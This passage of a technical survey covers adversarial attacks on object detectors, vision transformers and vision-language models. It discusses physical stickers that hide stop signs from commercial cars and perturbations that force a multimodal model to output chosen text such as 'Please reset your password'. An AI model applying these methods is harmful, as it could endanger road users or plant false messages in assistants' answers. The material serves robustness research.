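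None of these studies isolated the effect of resolution. The ensemble attacks reduced mAP most on objects smaller than 32 × 32 pixels. With four surrogates, they cut RTMDet-L's mAP by 23% on small objects and 8% on large ones. But random noise may also affect small objects more, and the noise results are not broken down by size. Lu and colleagues tested resolution more directly in 2017. They took ten pictures in which a small perturbation hid a stop sign from Faster R-CNN, halved the resolution and enlarged the pictures again. The detector then found all ten signs. Detectors often resize their input, so a perturbation computed at one size may not survive at another. YOLO also detected the signs that these small perturbations hid from Faster R-CNN.

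Some papers report much higher transfer. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) reports that images computed against YOLOv8 succeeded in 80% of cases on Faster R-CNN, 84% on RetinaNet and 74% on a detector with a Swin transformer, compared with 16% for the older attack DAG. These figures don't refute the small drops in mAP above, because success rate and mAP loss are different measures and both depend on how much distortion the attacker allows. They are, however, a reason not to treat EBAD's results as the limit of transfer.

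Recent work on transfer is mostly about adversarial patches, which are small, clearly visible areas of arbitrary pixels. *AdvSerial* (2026) tests them on pedestrian detectors. A patch computed on YOLOv5 succeeded in 87% of cases on YOLOv2, but patches from the YOLO family succeeded in only 4 to 30% on Faster R-CNN. Patches transferred better from Deformable DETR, a successor to DETR, to YOLO models (about 74% of cases) than in the other direction (16 to 62%). *SwitchPatch* (2025) studies patches that change from one effect to another in response to a separate trigger in the scene, and reports a similar pattern at lower rates. In its two better scenarios, patches transferred between YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 about half the time, and from YOLO to EfficientDet in 22 to 31% of cases. Since even visible patches often fail on detectors from other families, faint noise is unlikely to transfer better.

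### What a print and a camera do to a faint pattern

A printed picture goes through several changes the attacker doesn't control before it reaches the detector. The printer can't reproduce every colour on the screen, so it shifts some values by more than the perturbation budget. At a distance, the camera averages neighbouring pixels. If a perturbation raises one pixel by 8 and lowers the next by 8, then from twice as far away both fall on the same camera pixel and cancel out. A pattern of blocks 16 pixels wide would survive as blocks 8 pixels wide. Lens blur and movement also average neighbouring pixels. The camera adjusts brightness and colour, smooths away what looks like noise and compresses the frame, and the detector may resize the result.

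A faint perturbation depends on thousands of tiny changes that all have the right sign, so it has no reserve against any of this.

### The stop-sign dispute

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues tested how well adversarial images survive being printed and photographed. They computed perturbations against YOLO for 100 photographs of stop signs, printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. They measured the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that stop working after this process.

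| Attack | Destroyed at 0.5 m | Destroyed at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 78% | 82% |
| Iterative FGSM | 32% | 86% |
| L-BFGS (Szegedy and colleagues' method) | 51% | 93% |

FGSM used a budget of 51/255, well above the level at which changes are invisible, and smaller budgets did even worse. The researchers also fixed larger prints, still smaller than a real sign, to a stop sign and drove towards them with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO misclassified one perturbed sign as a sports ball in two frames and recognised it correctly in all the others.

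The table's right-hand column is probably based on few pictures, because YOLO found only 28% of the *unaltered* printed signs at 1.5 metres. Greater distance doesn't always weaken an attack. FGSM perturbations computed against a traffic-sign classifier were coarser, and their destruction rate fell from 70% at 0.5 metres to 22% at 1.5 metres. A pattern seems to work only within a certain range of distances. Lu and colleagues argued that a car could therefore take a majority vote over the frames as it approached. They left open whether anyone could build a pattern that works from most distances and angles.

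### Optimising over many views

The answer came within months. Instead of raising the loss for one picture, the attacker raises its average over many simulated views:

maximise the average over views t of L(t(x + δ), y)

Each t is a random change of size, angle, position or lighting. Anish Athalye and colleagues introduced this method in 2017 and called it "expectation over transformation". It averages over these changes as transfer attacks average over random crops, but the changes simulate the different views a camera might capture.

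A pattern that has to work in many views must be more visible, and the linear model from earlier gives a rough estimate of how much more. There, a budget of 8/255 moved the score by 4.7. Now suppose one pattern has to work in 25 views, and the signs of the slopes are unrelated from one view to the next. The best pattern follows the majority sign for each pixel value, which agrees with any given view for only about 58% of the values. At the same budget, it moves the score in each view by about 0.76. Moving each score by 4.7 would take a budget of about 50/255.

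Real views are related to one another, and this affects what the search finds. From view to view, the sign of the slope changes quickly for fine detail and slowly for broad areas. Averaging over views therefore favours large, smooth shapes, which are also the shapes people see best.

Lu and colleagues ran into exactly this later in 2017. They applied their stop-sign attack to frames from 12 videos at once. The resulting patterns worked digitally on new videos, but only with large changes to the sign, even when the search penalised the distance from a normal one. They then printed three of them and filmed them from a car, with an unaltered sign nearby. Pooled over all conditions, Faster R-CNN's detection rates were:

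| Pattern | Perturbed sign | Unaltered sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1, large change | 65% | 58% |
| 2, large change | 43% | 48% |
| 3, extreme change | 37% | 74% |

Only the extreme pattern made a clear difference, and the difference depended on the setting. Faster R-CNN detected the brighter of the pattern's two printed versions in 1 of 35 frames when it was seen against trees, and the unaltered sign in 29 of 35. The comparison is slightly biased against the attack because the unaltered sign was smaller. Some of these printed signs also fooled YOLO 9000. Halving the resolution had completely undone the faint perturbations, but it barely weakened the large patterns.

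Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, produced the strongest result of the period. Their first patterns failed whenever the sign moved to another part of the picture, so they placed and rotated it at random during the search. They minimised three terms:

λ · TV(δ) + NPS(δ) + average over views of the highest "stop sign" probability in any box

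Total variation (TV) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises fine grain, which had shortened the attack's range. NPS penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The table shows the share of video frames, filmed from up to 30 feet (9 metres) away, in which the detector missed the sign.

| | YOLOv2, indoors | YOLOv2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
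|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Two stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

The attack never used Faster R-CNN, so the results in the right half come entirely from transfer. That detector's high confidence threshold of 80% helped the attack somewhat, and the study gives no miss rate for a clean sign. Still, a majority vote would have failed against YOLOv2. *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) reports an earlier test by the same group, in which YOLO recognised the stickered sign only at close range, probably too late to brake.

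Faint perturbations usually stop fooling a detector when they are seen through a camera, and the patterns that still work look like graffiti or a badly printed sign.

### Tests on commercial cars

A production car runs a detector unknown to the attacker, along with further software that processes the detector's output. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three published sticker attacks on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They computed the stickers on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and drove past stop signs and 25 mph signs, three times per combination. In 28 of the 30 combinations, the stickers never hid the sign. The other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the original papers.

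Memory seems to be part of the reason. The researchers showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted on the sign. In such a car, one correct detection during the approach defeats a hiding attack. If an attack hides the sign with 90% probability at each of ten independent moments, it succeeds in 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of approaches. Memory makes it easier to attack with a false sign, because one false detection is enough. With only a 10% chance at each moment, such an attack succeeds in 65% of approaches. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some attacks dropped from about 50 to 90% to 6.6% or less, even though the attacker had full access to the model.

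Memory can't fully explain the cars' resistance, though. The car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car that failed had memory.

The success of a later attack is consistent with this asymmetry. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make pictures that look like street art but that detectors identify as traffic signs. Two commercial cars displayed the false sign, either a 5 km/h limit or a children's crossing, in 97% of runs. The study also tested SIB, an older pixel-based attack and one of the three that Wang and colleagues had tried. SIB's false stop sign fooled its surrogate, YOLOv3, in 98.6% of simulated scenes, but fooled most other detectors in under 5%. The new pictures had an average success rate of 82.7% across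 eight detectors.

Everything in these pictures is visible to people. Of 121 people surveyed, 21% thought they saw a real stop sign, and 41% thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life. The attack works because people and detectors use different cues. Without the word "STOP", only 19% of people still recognised a generated sign, while the detector recognised it in 82% of cases.

### Where an invisible perturbation is a practical threat

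Eykholt and colleagues point out that attacks on individual pixels assume control of the detector's input. That assumption is reasonable for uploaded files, because someone who posts a photograph to a service that scans for weapons or nudity chooses every pixel. The service may still resize or recompress the file, but the attacker can include those changes among the simulated views. The main obstacle is access to the detector. If the service runs a public model, the attacker can use white-box attacks. Attacks transfer poorly to unknown modern detectors, although a detector that loses little mAP may still miss the one object the attacker wants to hide.

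A tampered video stream is the other plausible case. Chow and colleagues' timings suggest that an intruder between the camera and the detector can add a precomputed universal perturbation to each frame in about a millisecond. But that intruder could also replay old footage, so faint noise is useful mainly when a guard is watching the same live picture and would notice the switch.

On present evidence, an invisible perturbation isn't a practical threat on a road sign, a T-shirt or anything else that a camera films from changing distances. A visible pattern that passers-by take for a sticker or an advertisement works better for an attacker.

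## How vision transformers are misled

Faint perturbations are most practical in uploaded files, and many systems that process such files now use a vision transformer (ViT) instead of a convolutional network. PGD works on a ViT as on any other network, because the loss still has a gradient for every pixel value. But a ViT divides the picture into squares and lets each one affect all the others, so different perturbations work on it and the attacker has new targets.

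### From tiles to tokens

The original ViT processes a picture in five steps:

1. It cuts the picture into square tiles that don't overlap. A picture of H × W pixels with tiles of P × P pixels gives H·W / P² tiles, so a 224-pixel picture with 16-pixel tiles gives 14 × 14 = 196. The name ViT-B/16 means a model of "base" size with 16-pixel tiles.
2. It multiplies the 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 pixel values of each tile by a matrix of learned weights. The result is the tile's token. Every tile uses the same matrix.
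3. It adds a vector to each token to mark the tile's position, and adds one extra "class token" that doesn't come from any tile.
4. It passes the tokens through a stack of layers, 12 in ViT-B. In each layer, self-attention mixes information between tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately.
5. It computes the class scores from the final class token.

For self-attention, the network multiplies each token by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. (DETR's queries, by contrast, are partly learned in advance.) It then computes:

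aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and aᵢⱼ is the attention that token i gives to token j. The weights for each token i add to 1, so its output is a weighted average of all the values. Each layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel and adds the result to the original tokens.

### How a change in one tile reaches the others

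If an attacker changes only tile j, its token changes, and so do its key and value. Every other token receives some of the new value, in proportion to its attention weight on tile j. The new key also changes the attention weights.

The change in the attention weights can be large. If a token spreads its attention equally over 196 tiles, each gets about 0.5%. If the attacker raises one tile's score (the term inside the exponential) by 5, that tile's share becomes e⁵ / (e⁵ + 195), or about 43%. The combined share of the other 195 tiles falls from 99.5% to 57%, although their pixels haven't changed.

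A change to one part of an image spreads more slowly through a convolutional network than through a vision transformer. A 3 × 3 convolution computes each cell from that cell and its eight neighbours, so on a 14 × 14 grid a change in one corner takes 13 such layers to reach the opposite corner, but only one layer of self-attention. The convolution's weights are also fixed after training, whereas attention weights depend on the image, so an attacker can partly control them.

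Some transformers limit this reach. The Swin transformer, for example, computes attention within small windows and shifts the windows between layers.

Attention links distant parts of an image, which helps an attacker who can change only a small area. An attacker who adds faint noise to the whole image already changes every tile, so we can't tell from the design alone which kind of network is easier to fool.

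### A lead measured in fractions of a step

Early comparisons of vision transformers (ViTs) and convolutional networks seemed to contradict one another. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) reported a robust accuracy of 59.8% for a ViT and at most 16.7% for convolutional networks. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) found the two kinds of network equally vulnerable to white-box attacks.

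The two sets of results conflict mostly because the perturbation budgets differ. Shao and colleagues' figures come from AutoAttack with a budget of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.25/255. Mahmood and colleagues allowed 0.062, or about 16/255, which is 62 times as much. At that budget, PGD reduced the accuracy of all seven of their ImageNet models (three ViTs and four convolutional networks) to 0%.

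The table gives Shao and colleagues' results for AutoAttack, with the budgets converted to steps out of 255.

| Model | Kind | No attack | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, trained with SAM | Transformer | 76.7 | 59.8 | 26.0 | 8.4 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 75.7 | 39.8 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | Neither | 73.8 | 34.5 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SEResNet50 | Convolutional, with channel attention | 75.7 | 21.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
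| VGG16 | Convolutional | 71.6 | 16.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 77.6 | 13.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| T2T-ViT-14 | Transformer with modified tiles | 80.1 | 12.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Swin-S | Transformer with windows | 81.8 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

ViTs' lead over CNNs in robustness is largest for perturbations too small for an ordinary image file to store. These files store pixel values in whole steps of 1/255, so rounding would erase a change of a quarter of a step. In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) found that PGD with a budget of 0.3/255 succeeded against ViT-B/16 on 63.6% of pictures and against ResNet-50 on 86.3%. At 1/255, the smallest change a file can store, the rates were 97.5% and 99.5%.

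The table also casts doubt on attention as the explanation. Swin-S and T2T-ViT-14 are transformers, yet they do worse than VGG16, a convolutional network from 2014. MLP-Mixer mixes its tiles without self-attention or ordinary convolutions, but it does better than every convolutional network in the study. The ViT that scored 59.8% was trained with SAM, which makes the loss less sensitive to changes in the weights. A ViT of the same design trained without SAM scored 39.8%, although its training data also differed.

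A weak attack can even reverse the robustness ranking of convolutional networks and ViTs. Mahmood and colleagues measured 60.9% robust accuracy for a large convolutional network under FGSM at 16/255, and at most 29.8% for the ViTs. PGD reduced the accuracy of all these models to zero.

The difference may matter more to an attacker who can only query the model. Benz and colleagues ran a score-based attack on 100 images with a limit of 10,000 queries each. It fooled ViT-B/16 on 91% of them and ResNet-50 on 94%, but successful attacks took an average of 1,307 queries on the ViT and 743 on the ResNet.

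### What training accounts for

Many comparisons set a large transformer against a small convolutional network. ViT-B, for example, has about 86 million weights, while ResNet-50 has about 25 million. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) compared ResNet-50 with a transformer closer in size, DeiT-S, which has 22 million weights and almost the same accuracy on clean pictures. When AutoAttack could change each pixel value by at most 0.25/255, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. Both fell to zero when the limit was 4/255.

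Bai and colleagues then gave both networks adversarial training, which trains a model on perturbed pictures, and tested them with AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Model | Activation function | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.5% | 35.5% |

An activation function is the nonlinear step between layers. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which creates a kink at zero, while GELU is a smooth curve of similar shape. Transformers normally use GELU and ResNets use ReLU. Replacing ReLU with GELU was enough to close the nine-point gap. Bai and colleagues suggest that the kink in ReLU weakens adversarial training.

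"Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?" concludes that convolutional networks become as robust as transformers if they adopt the transformers' training recipe, but its results show only that ResNet-50 and DeiT-S tied when each had training that suited it. Adversarial training collapsed when ResNet-50 used the transformers' optimiser, and heavy data augmentation (random changes to the training pictures) made it unstable. DeiT-S also failed at first, until the strength of its augmentation was increased gradually over the first ten epochs, or passes through the data. With the ResNet's recipe, DeiT-S's accuracy against a 100-step PGD attack fell from 40.3% to 31.9%.

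It is hard to define a fair comparison between transformers and other networks. In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) trained 49 network designs with the same techniques and still found transformers the most robust to adversarial noise, followed by MLP-Mixers and then convolutional networks. The five designs most robust to AutoAttack were all transformers.

This doesn't directly contradict the tie. Tang and colleagues' L∞ budgets start at 0.5/255, where undefended networks still differ, and a ranking doesn't measure the size of the differences. Bai and colleagues found their tie in one pair of networks after adversarial training. A shared training recipe can also favour one design, which is why Shao and colleagues used models that their developers had tuned separately.

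The two studies also differ on ordinary image damage such as blur and fog. Bai and colleagues found DeiT-S ahead of ResNet-50 by 9.9 points on a standard test of this, while Tang and colleagues ranked convolutional networks first. Some of the reported differences attributed to architecture therefore seem to depend on the training and the particular models compared.

These comparisons date from 2021 and cover the models of that time. They give little reason to expect that replacing a convolutional network with a ViT will stop a multi-step white-box attack.

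### Fine detail and broad waves

The advantage ViTs sometimes have seems to be resistance to perturbations in fine detail. Shao and colleagues computed PGD perturbations at 2.6/255 and removed either their low or their high frequencies. With only the high frequencies left, ViT-B/16 classified 33.4% of pictures correctly and ResNet-50 3.3%. With only the low frequencies left, the figures were 55.8% and 59.0%.

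Shao and colleagues applied the filter after computing the perturbation, so their test shows which of its frequencies mislead the model, but not how well ViTs would resist an attack designed around low frequencies.

A picture can be broken down into waves, each with a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets the position of its peaks. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2022) directly optimised attacks that can adjust the magnitudes, the phases or the pixel values while keeping the total squared change to the picture small.

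The strongest attack on ResNets changed pixel values, while the strongest on ViTs and Swin changed phases. At the same image quality, the transformers were at least as robust as ResNets against strong pixel attacks but more vulnerable to strong magnitude and phase attacks. The phase attack mostly altered low frequencies in images used against the transformers and high frequencies in images used against ResNet-50. When the typical change per pixel value was about one step or less, ViTs did no worse than ResNets under the magnitude and phase attacks.

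A benchmark that uses only PGD on pixels may overstate the robustness of transformers, because these perturbations contain much of the fine detail that convolutional networks are most sensitive to.

### Attacks on a single tile

An attacker can also put the whole perturbation into one tile, which covers about 0.5% of a picture with 196 tiles. Patch-Fool, which Yonggan Fu and colleagues introduced in 2022, selects a tile that already receives a lot of attention. It then changes the tile's pixels to raise the classification loss and draw more attention to the tile. The added attention spreads the tile's altered value to the other tokens. Kim and colleagues note that such local attacks are effective against transformers but usually leave a visible mark.

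The square's effect depends on its position relative to the grid. If a 16 × 16 square lines up with the grid, the attacker controls all 768 values behind one token. If the same square is 8 pixels too far right and 8 pixels too low, it covers a quarter of each of four tiles, so the attacker controls only a quarter of the values behind each of four tokens. Each altered pixel is also multiplied by different weights from those the attacker used to compute it.

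Visible adversarial patches don't always hurt transformers more than convolutional networks. Bai and colleagues tested undefended versions of DeiT-S, a transformer, and ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on pictures with four textured patches covering at most 10% of the picture. DeiT-S classified 47.7% of them correctly, and ResNet-50 classified 19.7% correctly.

Training also explains that gap. DeiT-S was trained with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another, so its training included partly covered pictures. ResNet-50 rose to 49.1% with CutMix and to 52.4% with a second kind of augmentation added. This attack doesn't target attention, so we can infer little from the result about resistance to Patch-Fool.

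The tile grid can also appear in perturbations that cover the whole picture. Benz and colleagues trained small networks to tell a vertical black stripe from a horizontal one, using one picture of each. Perturbations for the convolutional network had stripes all over the picture, because its filters respond to a stripe anywhere. Those for the ViT consisted of squares, probably because it splits the picture into tiles.

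The smallest successful perturbation had an L2 norm of 12.6 for the convolutional network and 27.8 for the ViT. A fully connected network, which has neither convolutions nor attention, needed 25.1. This suggests that the gap comes from convolution weakening the first network rather than attention strengthening the ViT, but the experiment used only two pictures, so it is only an illustration.

### Why a small shift scrambles the gradient

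The fixed grid creates a problem for attackers who compute perturbations on a ViT. If the picture shifts one pixel to the right, one column in every 16 crosses into the next tile, and the other pixels are multiplied by the weights previously applied to their neighbours. This changes every token, and self-attention passes the changes on. A convolutional network slides the same small filters over the whole picture, so a shifted picture gives roughly the same features in shifted positions.

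Zhao and colleagues measured the effect while developing M-Attack-V2, their transfer attack on commercial assistants. They computed the gradient for each of two random crops of a picture, then measured the cosine similarity of the two gradients where the crops overlapped. Unrelated gradients would have a similarity of about 0.

With ViT-based encoders, the similarity fell below 0.1 once the crops' IoU was under 0.8. For two crops 224 pixels wide, an IoU of 0.8 corresponds to a sideways offset of about 25 pixels, or one and a half tiles. A ViT's gradients also have sharp spikes, so two similar patterns can fail to match if they are a few pixels apart.

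A ResNet-50's gradient pattern stayed much the same when the crops overlapped widely. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with gradient maps, so the contrast is less precise than the ViT measurement. Random crops also change what is included at the edges of the picture, so the grid may not cause the whole effect. Shifting a picture by exactly one tile would be a cleaner test, because the pixels would line up with the grid again.

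For the attacker, unstable gradients mean that each step of PGD partly undoes the previous one. M-Attack-V2 reduces the problem by averaging the gradients of K crops at each step. If one crop's gradient has variance σ², and the parts specific to each crop have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is at most:

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρ · σ²

With ten crops and no correlation, the variance falls to a tenth. With a correlation of 0.2, it falls only to 0.28 of the original, and adding more crops can't bring the bound below 0.2. In practice, the similarity between the gradients of successive steps rose from nearly zero in the original M-Attack to about 0.2 in M-Attack-V2, which also steadies the search in other ways.

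When Zhao and colleagues removed the averaging, success fell from 58% to 44% on GPT-6 Luna and from 68% to 57% on GPT-6 Astra.

They also found that transfer between image encoders depends on tile size, and describe transfer across tile sizes as the hardest kind. Their scores only partly support this. Perturbations computed on each of the two CLIP encoders with 16-pixel tiles scored 0.53 and 0.57 on the other, but averaged only 0.32 and 0.36 on encoders with 32-pixel tiles. Perturbations from the two encoders with 32-pixel tiles, however, averaged 0.54 and 0.57 on the 16-pixel encoders, about the same as on each other. One possible reason is that every boundary in the 32-pixel grid is also a boundary in the 16-pixel grid, but not vice versa.

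### Transfer between the two designs

In the early studies, perturbations transferred well within each model family and poorly between families. Benz and colleagues tested this with seven steps of iterative FGSM at 16/255. Their success rate counts every wrong answer, even those the attack didn't cause, so the last column of the table gives the target's error rate without any attack.

| Surrogate | Target | Wrong after the attack | Wrong without it |
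|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | 84.7% | 10.7% |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | 81.6% | 7.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | 31.7% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | 17.7% | 9.3% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-L/16 | 13.6% | 10.7% |

Perturbations computed on ResNet-50 raised ViT-L's error rate by only about three percentage points. Perturbations computed on the ViT raised ResNet-50's error rate more, but much less than those computed on another ResNet.

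Mahmood and colleagues found the same imbalance using only images that both models had classified correctly. On ImageNet, perturbations made on a variant of ResNet-50 pretrained on a larger dataset fooled ViT-L/16 11.8% of the time, while those made on ViT-L/16 fooled the ResNet variant 34.3% of the time. Shao and colleagues suggest that perturbations made on a ViT work on more models because they rely less on fine patterns that only one model uses.

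Low transfer suggests combining both kinds of model as a defence, since a perturbation that fools one may fail on the other. Mahmood and colleagues found that such a combination held up well against the black-box attacks they tried, but they broke it with a white-box attack called SAGA. SAGA adds the two models' gradients, weighting the ViT's by its attention, so that each step moves the image towards one that fools both.

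Stronger transfer attacks have since weakened that argument by showing that simple attacks transferred poorly between convolutional networks and vision transformers partly because the attacks themselves were weak. In the comparison by Wang, Ge and colleagues, the attack OPS used only a ResNet-50 as its surrogate and had an average success rate of 90.4% on 12 other models, four of them vision transformers. Its average on those four must have been at least 71%, even if it fooled the other eight models every time.

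### Falsifying the explanation

Some users check a ViT's answer with a heatmap that shows which tiles supported it. An attacker can target that check as well. In a paper for the AAAI conference in 2026, Zheng, Li and Liu, in *Manipulating the Mind’s Eye*, presented A-SAGE, an attack that changes both the label and the heatmap. It runs PGD on a loss with three parts:

- A classification part lowers the score and probability of the true label.
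- An entropy part spreads attention out. For each token, entropy is −Σ aᵢⱼ log₂ aᵢⱼ, which is 0 if all attention goes to one token and about 7.6 if it is equal over 196. The attack raises the average over all layers and heads, much as the dispersion attack on DETR pushes attention towards equal weights.
- A relevance part changes the heatmap. The attack marks the tiles that mattered most in the clean picture, then lowers their relevance and raises that of the rest.

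The heatmap comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with a label's score and divides it backwards through the layers until each tile has a share. The heatmap is therefore related to the attention weights but not identical to them.

Zheng and colleagues' headline success rates are 79.4% on ViT-B and 49.7% on ResNet-50, with no access to either model. They used a budget of 16/255 and CaiT-S, another vision transformer, as the surrogate. Results with other surrogates are weaker. The table compares A-SAGE with FDAP, a 2024 attack that disrupts a model's features in general.

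| Surrogate | A-SAGE on ViT-B | FDAP on ViT-B | A-SAGE on ResNet-50 | FDAP on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-S | 79.4% | 16.7% | 49.7% | 40.4% |
| DeiT-B, distilled | 67.1% | 20.2% | 43.8% | 45.4% |
| ConViT-B | 54.9% | 21.7% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | (surrogate) | (surrogate) | 21.6% | 37.1% |

A-SAGE transfers much better to ViT-B, but it beats FDAP on ResNet-50 with only one of the four surrogates. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, it does worse on ResNet-50 than plain momentum, which reaches 35.0%.

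The parts that target attention and relevance also contribute less than the paper's emphasis on them suggests. With the distilled DeiT as surrogate, the full attack averaged 83.0% over eight transformers, including the surrogate. The classification part alone averaged 76.0%, far above FDAP's 59.5% on the same models, so most of the advantage over FDAP must come from something other than the attack on the explanation.

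Zheng and colleagues say that the new heatmaps look like plausible reasons for the wrong label. In one example, ViT-B labels an espresso "eggnog" and the heatmap highlights the white froth. But the relevance part of the loss only moves relevance away from the tiles that mattered before, so nothing in the loss ties the heatmap to the new label. In the same example, another model's heatmap drifts towards the background.

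They measure the cosine similarity between the heatmaps before and after the attack, and the values centre on zero. This shows that the two heatmaps are unrelated, as one might expect once the model has changed its answer, but not that the new heatmap would convince anybody. Testing that would mean showing people the altered images with their labels and heatmaps and asking whether they trust the result.

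## How a perturbed image misleads a vision-language model

Most vision-language models contain a vision transformer and share its weaknesses. But they answer in free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, so an attacker can aim for a false description, a wrong answer to one question, or an exact string of words.

### From picture to sentence

The usual design has three parts: an image encoder, a projector and a language model. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that appears in much of this research, works as follows:

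1. The image encoder, a ViT, turns the picture, resized to 336 × 336 pixels, into 576 tokens, one for each tile of 14 × 14 pixels.
2. The projector, a small network, converts each token into a vector of the kind the language model uses for words.
3. The language model reads these vectors alongside the vectors for the user's question.
4. It computes a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete.

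The probability of a whole answer y₁, y₂, …, given a picture x and a question t, is therefore a product:

p(y | x, t) = p(y₁ | x, t) · p(y₂ | y₁, x, t) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x, t) · …

LLaVA's encoder comes from CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has two networks, one for pictures and one for text, trained together on captioned pictures. Training makes each picture's embedding more similar to its own caption's embedding and less similar to those of the other captions in the batch, so a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" end up with similar embeddings.

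Other models connect the image encoder to the language model differently. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the Q-Former, a projector in which 32 learned queries collect information from the encoder's output, so the language model reads 32 vectors instead of hundreds. OpenFlamingo gives its language model extra attention layers that look up the image features. In all these designs, the language model gets information about the image only through the encoder, so an encoder error can affect every answer.

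Developers typically first train the projector on pictures and captions, with the language model frozen, and then tune the system to follow instructions. Many reuse a public encoder, so an attacker has part of the model even when the rest is secret.

### Pulling an embedding from "dog" towards "cat"

The usual measure of how well two embeddings match is cosine similarity, which depends on their directions and ignores their lengths:

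cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "dog" at (1, 0) and "cat" at (0.6, 0.8). A photograph of a dog has the embedding (0.96, 0.28), and a perturbation moves it to (0.80, 0.60). All four vectors have length 1, so the similarity between any two is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers.

| Photograph | Embedding | Similarity to "dog" | Similarity to "cat" |
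|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Perturbed | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.96 |

The embedding has turned by about 21 degrees, and "cat" is now the better match. Real CLIP embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and their similarities are much lower. A picture that matches a text well may score only about 0.3.

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, turned this idea into an attack called AttackVLM. One version uses PGD to raise the similarity between the perturbed picture and a target text. The other generates a picture from the target text and matches the perturbed picture to that. With full access to one CLIP model, ViT-B/32, they measured these average similarities to the target text:

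| Picture | Similarity to the target text |
|---|---|
| Unrelated photograph | 0.142 |
| Picture generated from the target text | 0.313 |
| Photograph perturbed to match the generated picture | 0.302 |
| Photograph perturbed to match the text | 0.570 |

Each perturbation took less than a second to compute. An image perturbed to match the text directly scores far higher than a picture that really shows the target, which suggests that the perturbation exploits quirks of this particular CLIP model. *V-Attack* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) supports this, because it tested both versions on four other vision-language models and found that matching a picture worked better than matching the text on every one. Neither version worked well, with scores of at most 0.13 out of 1, but the task was to change one object and AttackVLM targets the whole picture.

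### Two places to attack

AttackVLM computes its loss at the encoder's output. The language model then works normally on the wrong information. If the encoder's output resembles its output for a cat photograph, the language model can describe the cat, guess its breed and answer follow-up questions consistently.

Alternatively, the attacker can compute the loss on the model's output text, choosing a target text y* and minimising −log p(y* | x + δ, t). The gradient runs back through the language model, the projector and the encoder to the pixels. This requires the weights of the whole model and more computation, and the attacker has to assume a question t. But the attacker can choose the exact wording, including words that wouldn't describe any picture.

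### Setting the exact words

An early demonstration came from Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*. They attacked OpenFlamingo, which had 9 billion weights and a CLIP encoder, with budgets of only 1/255 and 4/255. They counted a targeted attack as successful only if the complete target caption appeared in the output. After 500 steps, the success rates were:

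| Target caption | 1/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| "Please reset your password" | 51.7% | 100% |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" | 4.0% | 83.8% |

A longer caption is harder to force because the same perturbation has to make every word come out right, one after another.

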